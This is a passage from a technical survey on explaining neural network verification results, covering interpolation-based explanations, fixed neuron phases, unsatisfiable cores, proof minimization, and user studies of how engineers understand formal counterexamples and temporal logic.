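
An explanation can cover more of the failing region when it relates features to each other. The table compares the best possible result for each shape on the toy violation, using the volumes calculated earlier for the region's two polytopes.

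| Shape | Description | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Features held at exact values | x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.1 | 0% |
| Largest box | x1 > 0.711, x2 < 0.211 and x3 < 0.789 | 4.8% |
| Polytope with the counterexample's phases | x1 − x2 > 0.5 and x2 + x3 ≤ 1 | 10.4% |
| Full set of violations | x1 − x2 > 0.5 and x1 − 2·x2 − x3 > −0.5 | 11.5% |

The exact values describe a line, which has no volume. A box can extend only until any combination of its values would satisfy the property. Raising the limit on x2, for example, requires raising the limit on x1 by the same amount. Even the best box therefore covers only 42 percent of the failing region, while the polytope covers 91 percent.

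### Heart-attack predictions

Labbaf and colleagues compared these shapes on a network that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack from 13 medical measurements. The network has one hidden layer of 50 neurons. They used the program SpEXplAIn, which uses the solver OpenSMT, to compute explanations for 303 patients. The table gives averages, and its space explanations were computed with weak interpolation.

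| Explanation | Features no longer fixed to one value | Equations and inequalities | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient subset | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| Box | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| Space explanation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |

Computing a space explanation takes only one solver call because a single proof contains all the information needed for the interpolant. For the same reason, the computing time hardly grew when Labbaf and colleagues enlarged images of digits from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels, while the time for VeriX, which checks pixels separately, rose steeply.

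In most comparisons, the space explanation and the box for the same patient each covered some inputs that the other missed. However, interpolation can start from a box instead of a single input, and the resulting explanation then contained the whole box and more. This took 2.5 seconds on average and produced longer formulas.

An explanation with 51 inequalities is hard to read, but many of them may be unnecessary. SpEXplAIn can cut the formula down to a minimal core. This reduced the average number of inequalities from 51 to 6.4, which a person could study, and made the explanations more general. The reduction took about eight seconds per patient. On a network for estimating obesity and one for handwritten digits, it didn't finish within the time limit of two hours per dataset.

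The user can also ask about two features and leave the others at the patient's values. In one example, the network's predicted risk rises with age and falls as blood pressure increases. Labbaf and colleagues present this relation as resembling the real world, but doctors regard high blood pressure as a risk factor for heart attacks, so the network may have learned something wrong. The formula is guaranteed to describe what the network does, but that behavior may not be medically correct.

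The method's main weakness was that it scaled poorly to deeper networks. On digit networks with one to four hidden layers, its computing time rose much faster with each added layer than VeriX's did. OpenSMT is a general-purpose solver, and the number of cases multiplies from layer to layer.

### Guiding the solver or fixing the phases

*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving the solver the neurons' phases on the sample. It compares four settings.

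| Setting | What the solver receives |
|---|---|
| Direct | the if-then-else encoding of every neuron, as in the 2025 work |
| Guide-all | the same encoding, with advice to try each neuron's phase on the sample first |
| Fix-all | only the phase that each neuron has on the sample |
| Hybrid | fixed phases for most neurons, and the guided if-then-else encoding for the rest |

Guide-all changes only the order in which the solver works through the problem. Each piece of advice is an extra true-or-false variable that, when true, imposes the suggested phase. The solver tries these variables first, layer by layer, and skips any that conflict with what it has already established. General-purpose solvers normally have no information about layers, so they may start with a neuron deep in the network whose phase depends on hundreds of others.

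Fix-all changes the problem. For the toy violation, the network becomes h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = 0, so y = x1 − x2. Weak interpolation then gives x1 − x2 > 0.5. This formula isn't a correct explanation on its own, because the input (1, 0.45, 1) satisfies it but activates h2, and the real output is only 0.1.

Kolárik and colleagues therefore add the phase conditions to the explanation, here x1 − x2 > 0 and x2 + x3 ≤ 1, which exclude the false example. They prove that the combined formula is always correct. On any input that meets the phase conditions, the simplified network and the real one compute the same output, so what the interpolant guarantees for the simplified network also holds for the real one. For the toy violation, the result is the polytope that covers 10.4 percent of all inputs.

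A neuron whose z is almost zero on the sample is a poor candidate for fixing, because the phase condition would put the edge of the explanation right next to the sample. Kolárik and colleagues suggest keeping the if-then-else encoding for such neurons, for example when z is within 0.001 of zero.

Hybrid also uses a gradient-based attack to find a nearby input with a different class, then compares the neurons' phases on the two inputs. It leaves open the neurons that change phase, because they may help determine where the class changes. In the toy network, such an attack could move from (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) to (0.7, 0.3, 0.4), where the output is a permitted 0.4. Neither neuron changes phase between these inputs, so Hybrid would fix both and give the same result as Fix-all.

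Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, reach much the same explanation without interpolation. They explain decisions by networks that control autonomous systems. They list the phase conditions and the condition for the chosen action, then use a linear solver to remove every inequality that follows from the others. For the toy violation, this method would remove x1 − x2 > 0, which follows from x1 − x2 > 0.5, and return the same polytope.

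### Results on deeper networks

Kolárik and colleagues tested their settings on five datasets:

| Dataset | Inputs | Classes | Hidden layers | Time limit per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 3,072 | 43 | 1–14 | 15 min |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 10 | 1–14 | 10 min |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 10 | 1–14 | 10 min |
| Heart-attack risk | 13 | 2 | 1–8 | 5 min |
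| Obesity | 15 | 7 | 1–8 | 5 min |

The experiments used 100 randomly chosen samples from each dataset and networks with 50 neurons in every hidden layer. In the average times, each timeout counts as twice the time limit.

Direct never finished on networks with more than four hidden layers. Guide-all scaled much better even though it solves the same problem, which suggests that much of Direct's difficulty came from the order of the search. Fix-all was the fastest setting on the medical datasets and the traffic signs, but it often timed out on deeper networks for digits and photographs. Kolárik and colleagues attribute this to OpenSMT's linear solver, which came close to its worst case in these cases. Hybrid avoided these slowdowns and was usually the fastest or second-fastest setting.

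VeriX beat all the settings only on the heart-attack data, by a small margin, and was much slower on images. The comparison doesn't include the improved VeriX+, which Kolárik and colleagues couldn't get to run on most of their networks. All the methods had more trouble with 200 neurons per layer. Fix-all still scaled well on traffic signs, while VeriX failed on most of the image networks but did well on the medical ones.

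Fixing phases also helped a different kind of solver. In a smaller experiment, Kolárik and colleagues treated the layers of a network as steps of a program and searched for statements that stay true from one step to the next. On the medical datasets, this search mostly timed out with the full encoding and was much faster with fixed phases. The search failed on all the image datasets.

### Why fixing phases made explanations more general

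An explanation from Fix-all can't extend beyond the region where every fixed neuron keeps its phase. Direct has no such limit, so one might expect its explanations to cover more. Kolárik and colleagues found the opposite when they compared explanations for the heart-attack networks with one to four hidden layers, using strong interpolation:

- 98 percent of the Direct and Guide-all explanations were equivalent.
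- Fix-all's explanation contained Guide-all's in 100 percent of cases.
- Hybrid's explanation contained Guide-all's in 95 percent of cases.
- Fix-all's explanation contained Hybrid's in 98 percent of cases.

Kolárik and colleagues give two reasons. The region with the sample's phases is still large enough to generalize within, and interpolation works better when the constraints are simple and leave few cases open.

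In the toy network, for example, Direct with strong interpolation might return x1 − x2 ≥ 0.8 and x2 + x3 ≤ 0.5. The second inequality keeps h2 inactive, but its limit of 0.5 comes from the sample. Fix-all adds the phase condition unchanged, with the limit of 1 at which h2 changes phase, so it returns x1 − x2 ≥ 0.8 and x2 + x3 ≤ 1. Its explanation therefore contains Direct's and covers 1.9 percent of all inputs, compared with 0.9 percent for Direct's.

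The sizes of the 2025 explanations suggest that something similar happens in real networks. On average, an explanation had about as many inequalities as the network had neurons and alternative classes combined. The heart-attack network has 50 neurons and one alternative class, and its explanations averaged 51 inequalities. The digit network has 200 neurons and nine alternative classes, and its explanations averaged 209. The obesity network has 40 neurons and six alternative classes, and its explanations averaged 45.8. One would expect these sizes if the solver ruled out the opposite phase of every neuron and then each alternative class. If so, Direct usually stayed within the sample's phases and rarely used its theoretical advantage.

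Weak interpolation can reverse the result. In the toy network, Direct can then cover the full failing region, while Fix-all can cover at most 10.4 percent of it. In the experiments with weaker algorithms, often neither explanation contained the other. For the single-layer heart-attack network, Fix-all and Hybrid still cover the most in the examples that Kolárik and colleagues plotted in two dimensions.

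Strong explanations are also small, so it may not take much to improve on them. Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues estimated in *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks* how much of the input space the 2025 heart-attack explanations cover. The average was 0.0008 percent with strong interpolation, 0.03 percent with mid and 0.35 percent with weak. These figures look worse than they are, because with 13 features, even a box that spans 40 percent of every feature's range fills only about 0.0007 percent of the space. But many of the strong explanations had no volume at all, because they kept at least one feature at its exact value.

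The advantage of Fix-all may not extend to larger networks. Each additional neuron adds a condition, so the region of inputs that share the sample's phases tends to shrink. In the ACAS Xu experiment by Gopinath and colleagues, rules based on such regions covered only about 1.5 recorded inputs each. Kolárik and colleagues couldn't compare Fix-all with Direct beyond four layers, because Direct produced no explanations there.

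### Formulas of many megabytes

The more general explanations are also much larger. An explanation from VeriX takes up a few kilobytes, while those in the 2026 experiments can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, depending on the network and the number of inputs. For a deep image network with 14 layers of 50 neurons, Fix-all adds 700 phase conditions. Each can contain a coefficient for every one of the 3,072 inputs, so the conditions can contain more than two million numbers in total.

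Kolárik and colleagues respond that people can interpret the explanations despite their size, because a program can turn them into a picture within seconds. They use techniques from Leopardi and colleagues, who call the formulas themselves unreadable and extract simpler objects from them.

For digits, the simpler object is the minimum norm point, roughly the darkest image that satisfies the formula. Pixels that stay bright in this image are necessary to the explanation. In the three digits Kolárik and colleagues show, Fix-all could darken more of the image than Guide-all, while VeriX could turn only a few isolated pixels black.

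For medical data, Leopardi and colleagues look for the longest straight line that fits inside the explanation. Moving along this line changes several features together without changing the class. In one example, age (X1) and cholesterol (X5) are both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the network's prediction is guaranteed if X1 is between 0.3 and 1 and X5 = −0.096·X1 + 0.24. This rule is easy to read, but it covers only a line, so it loses most of the generality that justified the long formula. In four of the paper's eight examples, the explanation was so close to a sphere that the direction of the line meant little.

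The toy network shows that these summaries can hide the cause of a violation. For the polytope with the counterexample's phases, the minimum norm point is at the edge, close to (0.5, 0, 0). It shows that x2 and x3 can drop to zero and x1 to about 0.5, but not that the difference between x1 and x2 matters. The longest line runs between points close to (0.5, 0, 1) and (1, 0.5, 0). Along it, x1 stays about 0.5 above x2, the relation an engineer needs. But x3 also falls steadily as x2 rises, which is an accident of the polytope's shape. An engineer who saw only the line couldn't tell which of the two relations causes the violation.

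The reply therefore addresses computing time better than understanding. Leopardi and colleagues report no test with doctors or other users. Removing unnecessary inequalities seems a better answer where it works, as on the small heart-attack network, because the shorter formula keeps both the relations between features and the full guarantee.

### Smooth activation functions

Some networks use smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. These functions have no phases to fix, so they can't be encoded exactly in linear arithmetic. Functions made of straight pieces are easier to encode. For example, the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number instead of replacing them with zero, has two phases like the ReLU.

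For smooth functions, Kolárik and colleagues propose an approximation that contains the real curve, as the triangle does for the ReLU. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the usual approach of finding one or more straight lines above the curve and others below it for all values of z within its bounds. An explanation based on such an approximation is still correct but may be less general.

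A loose approximation may leave some cases with no explanation at all, because interpolation needs a contradiction and the approximation may not produce one even when every input is fixed. For example, on the input (0.9, 0.3, 0.4), the toy network's output is 0.6, which violates the property. With bounds of −1 and 1, however, the triangle encoding allows h1 to be as low as 0.6 and h2 to be as high as 0.35. The output could then be 0.25, so the solver can't confirm the violation and has no proof from which to build an interpolant.

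Tighter bounds would also help here. Limiting each neuron's z to a narrow range around its value on the sample, and adding this limit to the explanation, could provide them. The argument that shows Fix-all is correct would apply to this approach too. Kolárik and colleagues tested only ReLU networks, so it is unclear how much generality either approach would lose in practice.

### What changes for violations

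In a classification query, B includes the condition that some other class scores higher than the predicted one. With 43 kinds of traffic sign, the solver must rule out 42 possibilities, even if every phase is fixed. A robustness violation has only one allowed label, so fixing every phase leaves a single linear problem.

Other properties are more like classification. Property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks fails when "clear of conflict" gets the worst of the five scores. It holds when at least one of the other four advisories scores as badly or worse, so the solver must rule out four possibilities.

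The input bounds in B also change, from the whole input space to the property's region.

An engineer can cover violations with other phases by joining the explanations of several counterexamples with "or", since every input that satisfies any one explanation violates the property. In the toy network, the Fix-all explanations of (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and (1, 0.2, 1) together cover the full failing region. For larger networks, the engineer would need many counterexamples and could not be sure they had found them all.

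Labbaf and colleagues propose future work to find out why groups of inputs are misclassified. The ACAS Xu networks would be a natural test because their size is within the range that Fix-all handled on the medical data, and engineers could compare the resulting formulas with what they know about encounters between aircraft.

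## Cores and proofs: naming the constraints behind an answer

Interpolation starts from a solver's proof and removes the neurons, leaving a formula over the inputs. A solver can also report the proof itself, or an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the constraints that already contradict one another. Both can show which parts of the network an answer depends on. Researchers use cores to speed up later verification and proofs to let a separate program check UNSAT answers, but they developed neither to explain violations.

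### Phases that rule out a violation

Engineers often compress a network to fit it on a small device, either by rounding its weights (quantization) or by removing connections (pruning). A property verified before compression may not hold afterward. Li and Li's MUC-G4 checks the compressed network by reusing parts of the search that verified the original, instead of starting again.

Their solver splits the query on neuron phases, so each path through its search is a list of phases. When a path can't contain a violation, the solver removes phases from the list as long as the contradiction remains. The remaining phases form a minimal core. In the toy network, the path "h1 inactive, h2 active" contains no violation. When h1 is inactive, y can't exceed 0 whatever the phase of h2, so the core is just "h1 inactive". This core also rules out the path on which both neurons are inactive, so the solver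 can skip it.

To save time, the solver uses the triangle encoding for neurons it hasn't split on. Li and Li prove that any core found this way is also a core of the exact encoding, though it may not be minimal there.

If the solver finds a violation, it stores what Li and Li call a SAT core, which pairs the counterexample with the path that led to it. For the toy network, this could be (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) with "h1 active, h2 inactive". The name is misleading because these constraints don't contradict one another. Li and Li don't shorten the path, so it can include phases the violation doesn't need, such as h2's here.

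### Reusing cores after compression

Suppose compression reduces the weight of h1 in the toy network's output from 1 to 0.6, so y = 0.6·h1 − h2. The old counterexample now gives a permitted output of 0.48, but the input (1, 0, 0) has the same phases and gives 0.6, which is a violation. MUC-G4 would find this new counterexample quickly because it searches the old counterexample's path first. If it found nothing there, it would search the paths the first search didn't reach and then recheck the old cores.

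If the original answer was UNSAT, MUC-G4 rechecks each core on the compressed network. It searches the paths that contain a core only if that core no longer gives a contradiction.

| | ACAS Xu | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | quantization | pruning of 20% of connections |
| Networks | 45 | 8 |
| Properties | 1 and 2 | robustness around four images |
| Cores that remained valid | at least 95% in 94% of proofs | at least 80% in 47% of proofs |
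| Average speed-up | 14.1 times | 9.2 times |
| Previously undecided queries that it settled | 34% | 19% |

Quantization preserved the cores much better than pruning did. In 17 percent of the digit proofs, at most a fifth of the cores survived. On three digit queries, MUC-G4 was much slower than a search from scratch. Li and Li measured the speed-ups against their own basic solver to isolate the effect of the cores, so the results don't show that MUC-G4 is faster than a leading verifier.

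### Turning the question round

MUC-G4's minimal cores explain why parts of the search contain no violation. To explain a violation, the query has to fix inputs at the counterexample's values and assert that the property holds. If it leaves some inputs free, the constraints conflict only if the fixed inputs force the violation, as x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.1 do in the toy network.

Let z1 and z2 be the sums that h1 and h2 receive. With x1 and x2 fixed, the toy query has 14 constraints, and its only minimal core contains nine of them:

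- x1 = 0.9
- x2 = 0.1
- x3 ≤ 1
- z1 = x1 − x2
- z2 = x2 + x3 − 1
- h1 = ReLU(z1)
- h2 = ReLU(z2)
- y = h1 − h2
- y ≤ 0.5

The core leaves out only the lower bound on x3 and the general bounds on x1 and x2. It includes every constraint that describes the network, so it doesn't narrow down the cause. Even the constraint h2 = ReLU(z2) has to stay, although h2 can lower the output by at most 0.1. Without that constraint, the solver could give h2 any value, such as 0.5, and y would fall to 0.3.

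A finer encoding makes the core more informative. If the query states each ReLU as separate inequalities, the core needs to include only h1 ≥ z1 for the first neuron and h2 ≤ max(z2, 0) for the second. An engineer could then work out that h1 is at least 0.8 and h2 at most 0.1, so y is at least 0.7.

The core also depends on which constraints the solver may remove:

| Constraints the solver may remove | Minimal core for the toy violation |
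|---|---|
| Fixed input values only | x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.1 |
| Neuron phases only, as in MUC-G4 | empty |
| All constraints | the nine listed above |

The first row is the minimal sufficient subset that VeriX's method would find. The second row is empty because the conflict arises no matter which phases the solver assumes.

### What a proof of UNSAT contains

A core lists the conflicting constraints but doesn't show how they conflict. A proof does. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced a method for producing such proofs, which researchers built into Marabou. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, describe what these proofs contain:

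- a tree that records how the verifier split the query into cases
- a list of multipliers for each final case, showing that its constraints conflict
- lemmas, which are tighter bounds that the verifier derived from the ReLUs, each with its own multipliers

The multipliers come from the Farkas lemma, a result about linear constraints. If such constraints have no solution, it is always possible to multiply the equations by suitable numbers and add them up to get a clearly impossible result.

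The proof for the toy query needs no case split and only one lemma. Since x2 = 0.1 and x3 ≤ 1, z2 is at most 0.1, and therefore h2 is at most 0.1 too. Marabou also gives each ReLU an extra variable for the difference between its output and its input, here a1 = h1 − z1, which is never negative. The proof multiplies three equations by 1 and adds them:

- y − h1 + h2 = 0
- h1 − z1 − a1 = 0
- z1 − x1 + x2 = 0

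The sum is y + h2 − a1 − x1 + x2 = 0. But the left side can be at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.2, so it can't equal 0. A checker only has to repeat this arithmetic, which is much simpler than verifying the network.

### Removing unneeded steps

Marabou records every lemma it derives, including many that the final proof doesn't use. Isac and colleagues remove these in two steps.

The first step works backward from each final case and keeps only the lemmas used in that case's sum, plus any lemmas those depend on. In the toy proof, Marabou might also have recorded that h1 is at most 0.8. The sum doesn't use this bound, so the first step removes it.

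The second step removes lemmas that appear in the sum but aren't needed to keep it below zero. The toy sum is 0.2 below zero, so a lemma can be removed if this raises the sum by less than 0.2. If the original upper bound on h2 had been 0.25, the sum would still be at most −0.05 without the lemma, and the second step would remove it. With an original bound of 1, the lemma has to stay.

Isac and colleagues measured proof size by the number of lists of multipliers, one for each lemma and each final case.

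| Benchmark | Original size | After the first step | After both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 59,231 | 52,890 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 163,592 | 60,765 | 51,284 |
| Wine classification | 55,343 | 42,225 | 34,853 |
| Sentence classification | 55,067 | 17,136 | 10,119 |
| Handwritten digits | 49,202 | 15,200 | 8,820 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 11,982 | 8,017 |

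These are averages over queries that every version of the method solved. The reductions range from 37 to 82 percent. For ACAS Xu, the average checking time fell from 66 to 8 seconds, while verification took 11 percent longer. Smaller proofs also need less memory. Without minimization, 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries ran out of memory. With the first step alone, none did, and the number of proved properties rose from 82 to 107.

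The second step keeps as few lemmas as possible for each sum, but this doesn't guarantee the shortest proof, because other multipliers might need fewer lemmas. Some queries may have no short proof. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* points out that a method for producing reasonably short proofs for every UNSAT answer would show that NP equals coNP, which is a major open question in complexity theory.

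A proof can also provide cores. *Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that traces which phase decisions each final case used and skips later cases that combine the same decisions. These cores resemble MUC-G4's, but Picid gets them from the proof instead of testing each phase with the solver. On ACAS Xu, it proved 98 properties, compared with 84 for Marabou.

### How readable a proof is

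In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer propose a proof format called APTP and list human readability among its aims. Their example is a 27-line proof for a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons. Most of the lines declare variables and state the bounds on the inputs and outputs. The rest list four cases:

- neuron 4 is inactive
- neuron 4 is active and neuron 2 is inactive
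- neurons 4, 2 and 1 are active
- neurons 4 and 2 are active and neuron 1 is inactive

This is easy to read, but it doesn't explain why the property holds. The four cases cover every combination of phases, as they must in any complete proof. For the property to hold, none of them can contain a violation, but the file gives no reason why this is so and omits the network's weights, so a reader couldn't work out the reason from the file alone. The checker takes the weights from the network file and solves each case again with Gurobi.

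Leaving out the reasoning keeps the files small and makes the format suitable for different verifiers, but one short line can then stand for a difficult problem. In proofs from NeuralSAT, a case left about 600 neurons undecided on average. A proof can also contain many cases. The median was 36 for NeuralSAT and 180 for α,β-CROWN, and the largest proof in the tests had more than 10,000.

Picid's proofs include the reasoning and use Alethe, a standard format for logic solvers that several existing checkers accept. A published 17-line fragment shows that if a neuron's input is at least 1, the neuron is active and its output equals its input. A patient reader could follow every line, but an ACAS Xu proof contains tens of thousands of lemmas even after minimization, too many for anyone to read this way.

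Detailed proofs can still help a person find errors. When Picid can't justify a step, it leaves a marked hole in the proof. On one query, Picid answered UNSAT although Marabou had found a violation, and the holes showed which parts of the search might contain the missed counterexample. Such cases were rare. The paper states that over 99.9 percent of Picid's proofs were valid, but its results for the single-core version give 510 of 514, or 99.2 percent.

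Other work focuses on how machines check proofs. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing multipliers as exact fractions, so that rounding can't affect the check. *TorchLean* (2026) defines each network once in the proof assistant Lean and uses that definition both to run the network and to check certificates, which avoids errors in translating between separate definitions.

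### Evidence for a checker or an explanation for a person

A list of neuron constraints is currently much better as evidence for a checker than as an explanation for a person. Length is one reason, but even the nine-line toy core isn't very helpful, because its constraints have no meaning apart from the network.

*From Errors to Proofs* (2026) shows how useful a core can be when its constraints have a meaning. A language model translates a written problem into logical constraints. If they conflict, a program gives the model a minimal core, and the model must decide whether one of the constraints misrepresents the text or whether the problem really has no solution. To do this, the model can compare each constraint with the text. An engineer can't check z2 = x2 + x3 − 1 this way, because training produced the weights and there is no text to compare them with.

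Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, try to make proofs meaningful by connecting them to the input. They developed their method for properties that hold, not for violations. It uses the ranges that the verifier computed for the neurons in the last hidden layer to look for a small set of neurons that is enough to prove the property when the others contribute nothing. It then examines which input features these neurons respond to.

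In experiments on images of digits and small photographs, proofs for ordinary networks relied on input features with no meaningful connection to the label. Proofs for networks trained to be provably robust avoided such features but also left out some meaningful ones. An engineer who examines the features a proof relies on could learn that a network satisfies a property for the wrong reasons, which the proof alone wouldn't reveal.

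For the reversed toy query, where the claim to prove is that y stays above 0.5, the method would keep only h1. Its value is 0.8, which is enough to prove the claim if h2 contributes nothing. This answer is much clearer than the nine constraints, but it describes an altered network. The real h2 can lower the output by up to 0.1, and only the full proof shows that the violation remains when it does.

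## What people understand: studies of formal results and their explanation

The papers that introduced these formulas, cores and proofs measured their size, generality and computing time, but not whether engineers could use them. The best evidence on that question comes from conventional systems such as car electronics.

Engineers often verify such systems with a model checker, a program that tests whether a system with a finite number of states obeys a property at every step. Its counterexample is a sequence of states that violates the property, and each state lists the values of the system's variables. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation at Bosch* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) tested a tool that explains these counterexamples to automotive engineers. The study's plan, published in advance as *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation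 of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2021), describes raw counterexamples as lengthy and cryptic, and notes that a real system's specifications can run to hundreds of pages.

### From a list of states to a named fault

The tool works on systems made of components, each with a contract that states what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. When engineers divide a component into smaller ones, the smaller components' contracts must together deliver what the larger one guarantees. An engineer first has to write the requirements as contracts by hand. The next steps are automatic:

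1. A program translates the contracts into temporal logic, a language for stating how a system may behave over time.
2. The model checker tests whether the smaller components' contracts are enough to satisfy the larger component's, and returns a counterexample if they aren't.
3. The tool finds the conflicting requirements, the components they belong to, and the states and variables in which the conflict appears.
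4. It writes a statement in wording close to the original requirements, and highlights the faulty states and variables in the counterexample.

The engineer then corrects the design or the requirements and runs the check again.

One example in the study is an electronic power steering system with two redundant channels. The system as a whole guarantees that the primary channel is always the master and the secondary channel always the slave. But the primary channel's contract guarantees that it will remain master only when certain torque signals have the right values. The tool's statement quotes both guarantees, identifies the components they belong to, and adds that the primary channel is passive in state 1.3, where it should be master.

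### The Bosch survey and experiment

Kaleeswaran and colleagues first surveyed 41 Bosch engineers. All had some experience with formal methods, although about half had less than two years. Thirty found it at least slightly hard to identify inconsistent requirements, and 30 found it at least slightly hard to understand what caused the inconsistency. Even among the 11 self-rated experts, seven had trouble understanding the causes. One engineer said that "x < 10" and "x > 20" obviously conflict, but that the conflict is hard to see if one x is replaced by y and the link between x and y is stated elsewhere.

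Thirteen engineers who knew formal methods then took part in an experiment. They first studied a model checker's output for a simple airbag system. After watching a video about the tool, they studied its explanation of the power steering fault.

| Engineers, out of 13 | Model checker output | Tool's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the inconsistent components | 8 | 10 |
| Identified all the inconsistent requirements | 4 | 9 |
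| Gave the correct behavior for the faulty state | 4 | 7 |
| Thought they had understood the result | 6 | 12 |
| Felt confident that they understood the inconsistency | 6 | 13 |
| Thought that such a result could save time | 6 | 13 |

With the tool's explanation, 11 engineers also gave the correct reason for the inconsistency, and nine proposed a correct fix. With the model checker's output, only five identified any of the inconsistent requirements, and four of them gave a correct reason and fix.

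The tool's statement already named the components and requirements, so the engineers could have copied them, though some still missed part of the answer. The improvement in identifying them is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Explaining the reason and proposing a fix required more understanding, so those results are a better test of the tool.

In the first round, Kaleeswaran and colleagues highlighted the inconsistent requirements in the model checker's output to make the comparison fairer. Even so, only four engineers identified them all, which suggests that the highlighting didn't help much when the text was a long temporal logic formula.

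### Why the Bosch results are only suggestive

The experiment had no control group. Everyone saw the model checker's output first and the tool's explanation second, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Kaleeswaran and colleagues chose this design because a controlled experiment would need 30 to 40 engineers with the right knowledge, and they didn't expect to find that many. With only 13 participants, an increase from eight correct answers to ten could easily be due to chance.

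The two rounds also used different systems. Seven engineers found the power steering system in the second round difficult, while two said the same of the airbag system in the first. The harder system should have lowered the second-round scores, so the tool may have helped more than the figures show, but comparing scores across two different systems can't show how much more.

The ratings are less reliable than the task scores. The engineers were judging a tool developed at their own company, and Kaleeswaran and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made the answers more favorable, even though the answers were anonymous. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), a study of computer-generated explanations in another setting, shows why opinions alone can mislead. Explanations that people could act on improved their scores, but the same people might have rated placebo explanations,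 which contain no useful information, just as highly in a survey.

The engineers were also less enthusiastic about using the tool in their own work. Of the nine who gave an opinion, four said they would at least probably use it in their current project. Most of the others said it didn't fit their existing tools and processes. Two engineers pointed out that they still had to work out the correction themselves, and 11 of the 13 thought a list of suggested fixes would at least probably help.

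### Writing counterexamples as sentences

The Bosch tool's statements refer to requirements that engineers have already written in structured English. *A language for explaining counterexamples* (Moreira and Campos, 2024) describes another way to produce such sentences, using templates. Each template fits properties of a certain form, such as "A or B must always be true", and has gaps for values from the counterexample. An engineer also supplies phrases for the system's variables, such as "the current error code is 0".

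The example is a washing machine whose error code must be 0 unless the machine is in its error state. The model checker returns three states. In the first, the machine starts normally. In the second, it has detected an overload and entered the error state with code 4. In the third, someone has removed some laundry and the machine is checking the door, but the code is still 4. The tool fills in the template to explain that the code should always be 0 or the machine should be in its error state, but that neither is true in the last state, where the code is 4 and the machine is checking the door.

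This is easier to read than the list of states, but it leaves out the most useful information, which is that removing the laundry ended the error state without resetting the code. The reader learns only which condition failed and has to work out the rest from the full sequence. If no template fits the property, the tool gives no explanation. Moreira and Campos plan to test the explanations with users but haven't yet reported any results.

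The same technique could describe a counterexample for an ACAS Xu network, because all five inputs and all five advisories have names. The sentence might be "The intruder is far away and slow, and 'clear of conflict' has the worst score when it should not." The engineer would not have to convert the solver's units, but the sentence would not explain why the network gives that score.

### Judging what a formula allows

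People can also misunderstand a formula after someone has translated it into English. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with signal temporal logic (STL), a language for specifying what must be true of a system during given periods. For example, one formula requires a quantity z to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Researchers often describe such formulas as interpretable. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim and found none had tested it on anyone but the authors.

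The 62 participants in their experiment judged plans for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into any red players, who didn't move. Participants saw the starting positions and a specification that restricted the blue team's plans. They had to decide between three answers:

- every plan that meets the specification wins
- some plan that meets the specification loses
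- no plan can meet the specification

Each participant judged 30 cases and earned more for correct answers. Average accuracy was 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, meaning that every permitted plan won, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 percent.

Participants were much better at recognizing valid specifications than at noticing that a plan could lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many stopped looking once they found one winning plan. That habit is dangerous in safety work because a single permitted failure matters more than any number of successes.

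Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. The format made no significant difference to their accuracy, though they tended to prefer the English. When a tool turns formulas into sentences, readers may therefore like the sentences better without understanding them better.

The thirteen participants who were familiar with formal methods were somewhat more accurate than the others, but they were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. An engineer's confidence that they understand a formula, which the Bosch study also measured, is therefore poor evidence that they understand it.

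The 45 percent figure doesn't transfer directly to explanations of neural network violations. When a solver produces a formula for the failing region, it has already proved that every input covered by the formula violates the property, so the engineer doesn't have to check this. The formula also involves no sequence of events. But the engineer still has to picture everything the formula covers, and the participants in the experiment were bad at that.

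A single example may be easier to judge. Siu and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier study in which people decided whether one sequence of events satisfied a temporal logic formula, and found higher accuracy. Those participants had training in logic and chose between only two answers, which may explain part of the difference. Siu and colleagues recommend trying specifications together with example behaviors. For a violation, this could mean showing the formula next to the counterexample and a similar safe input.

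Practice seems to help less than one might hope. The follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), compared people who used active learning with feedback, people who used it without feedback, and people who didn't use it. Overall accuracy was 65 percent, higher than in the first study, but it didn't differ significantly between the three groups, so active learning doesn't explain the increase.

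Another approach does not require people to read formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a person labels example sequences and answers questions in ordinary language, and a program works out the formula. This helps people specify what they want, but an engineer who has found a violation still has to find out what the network does.

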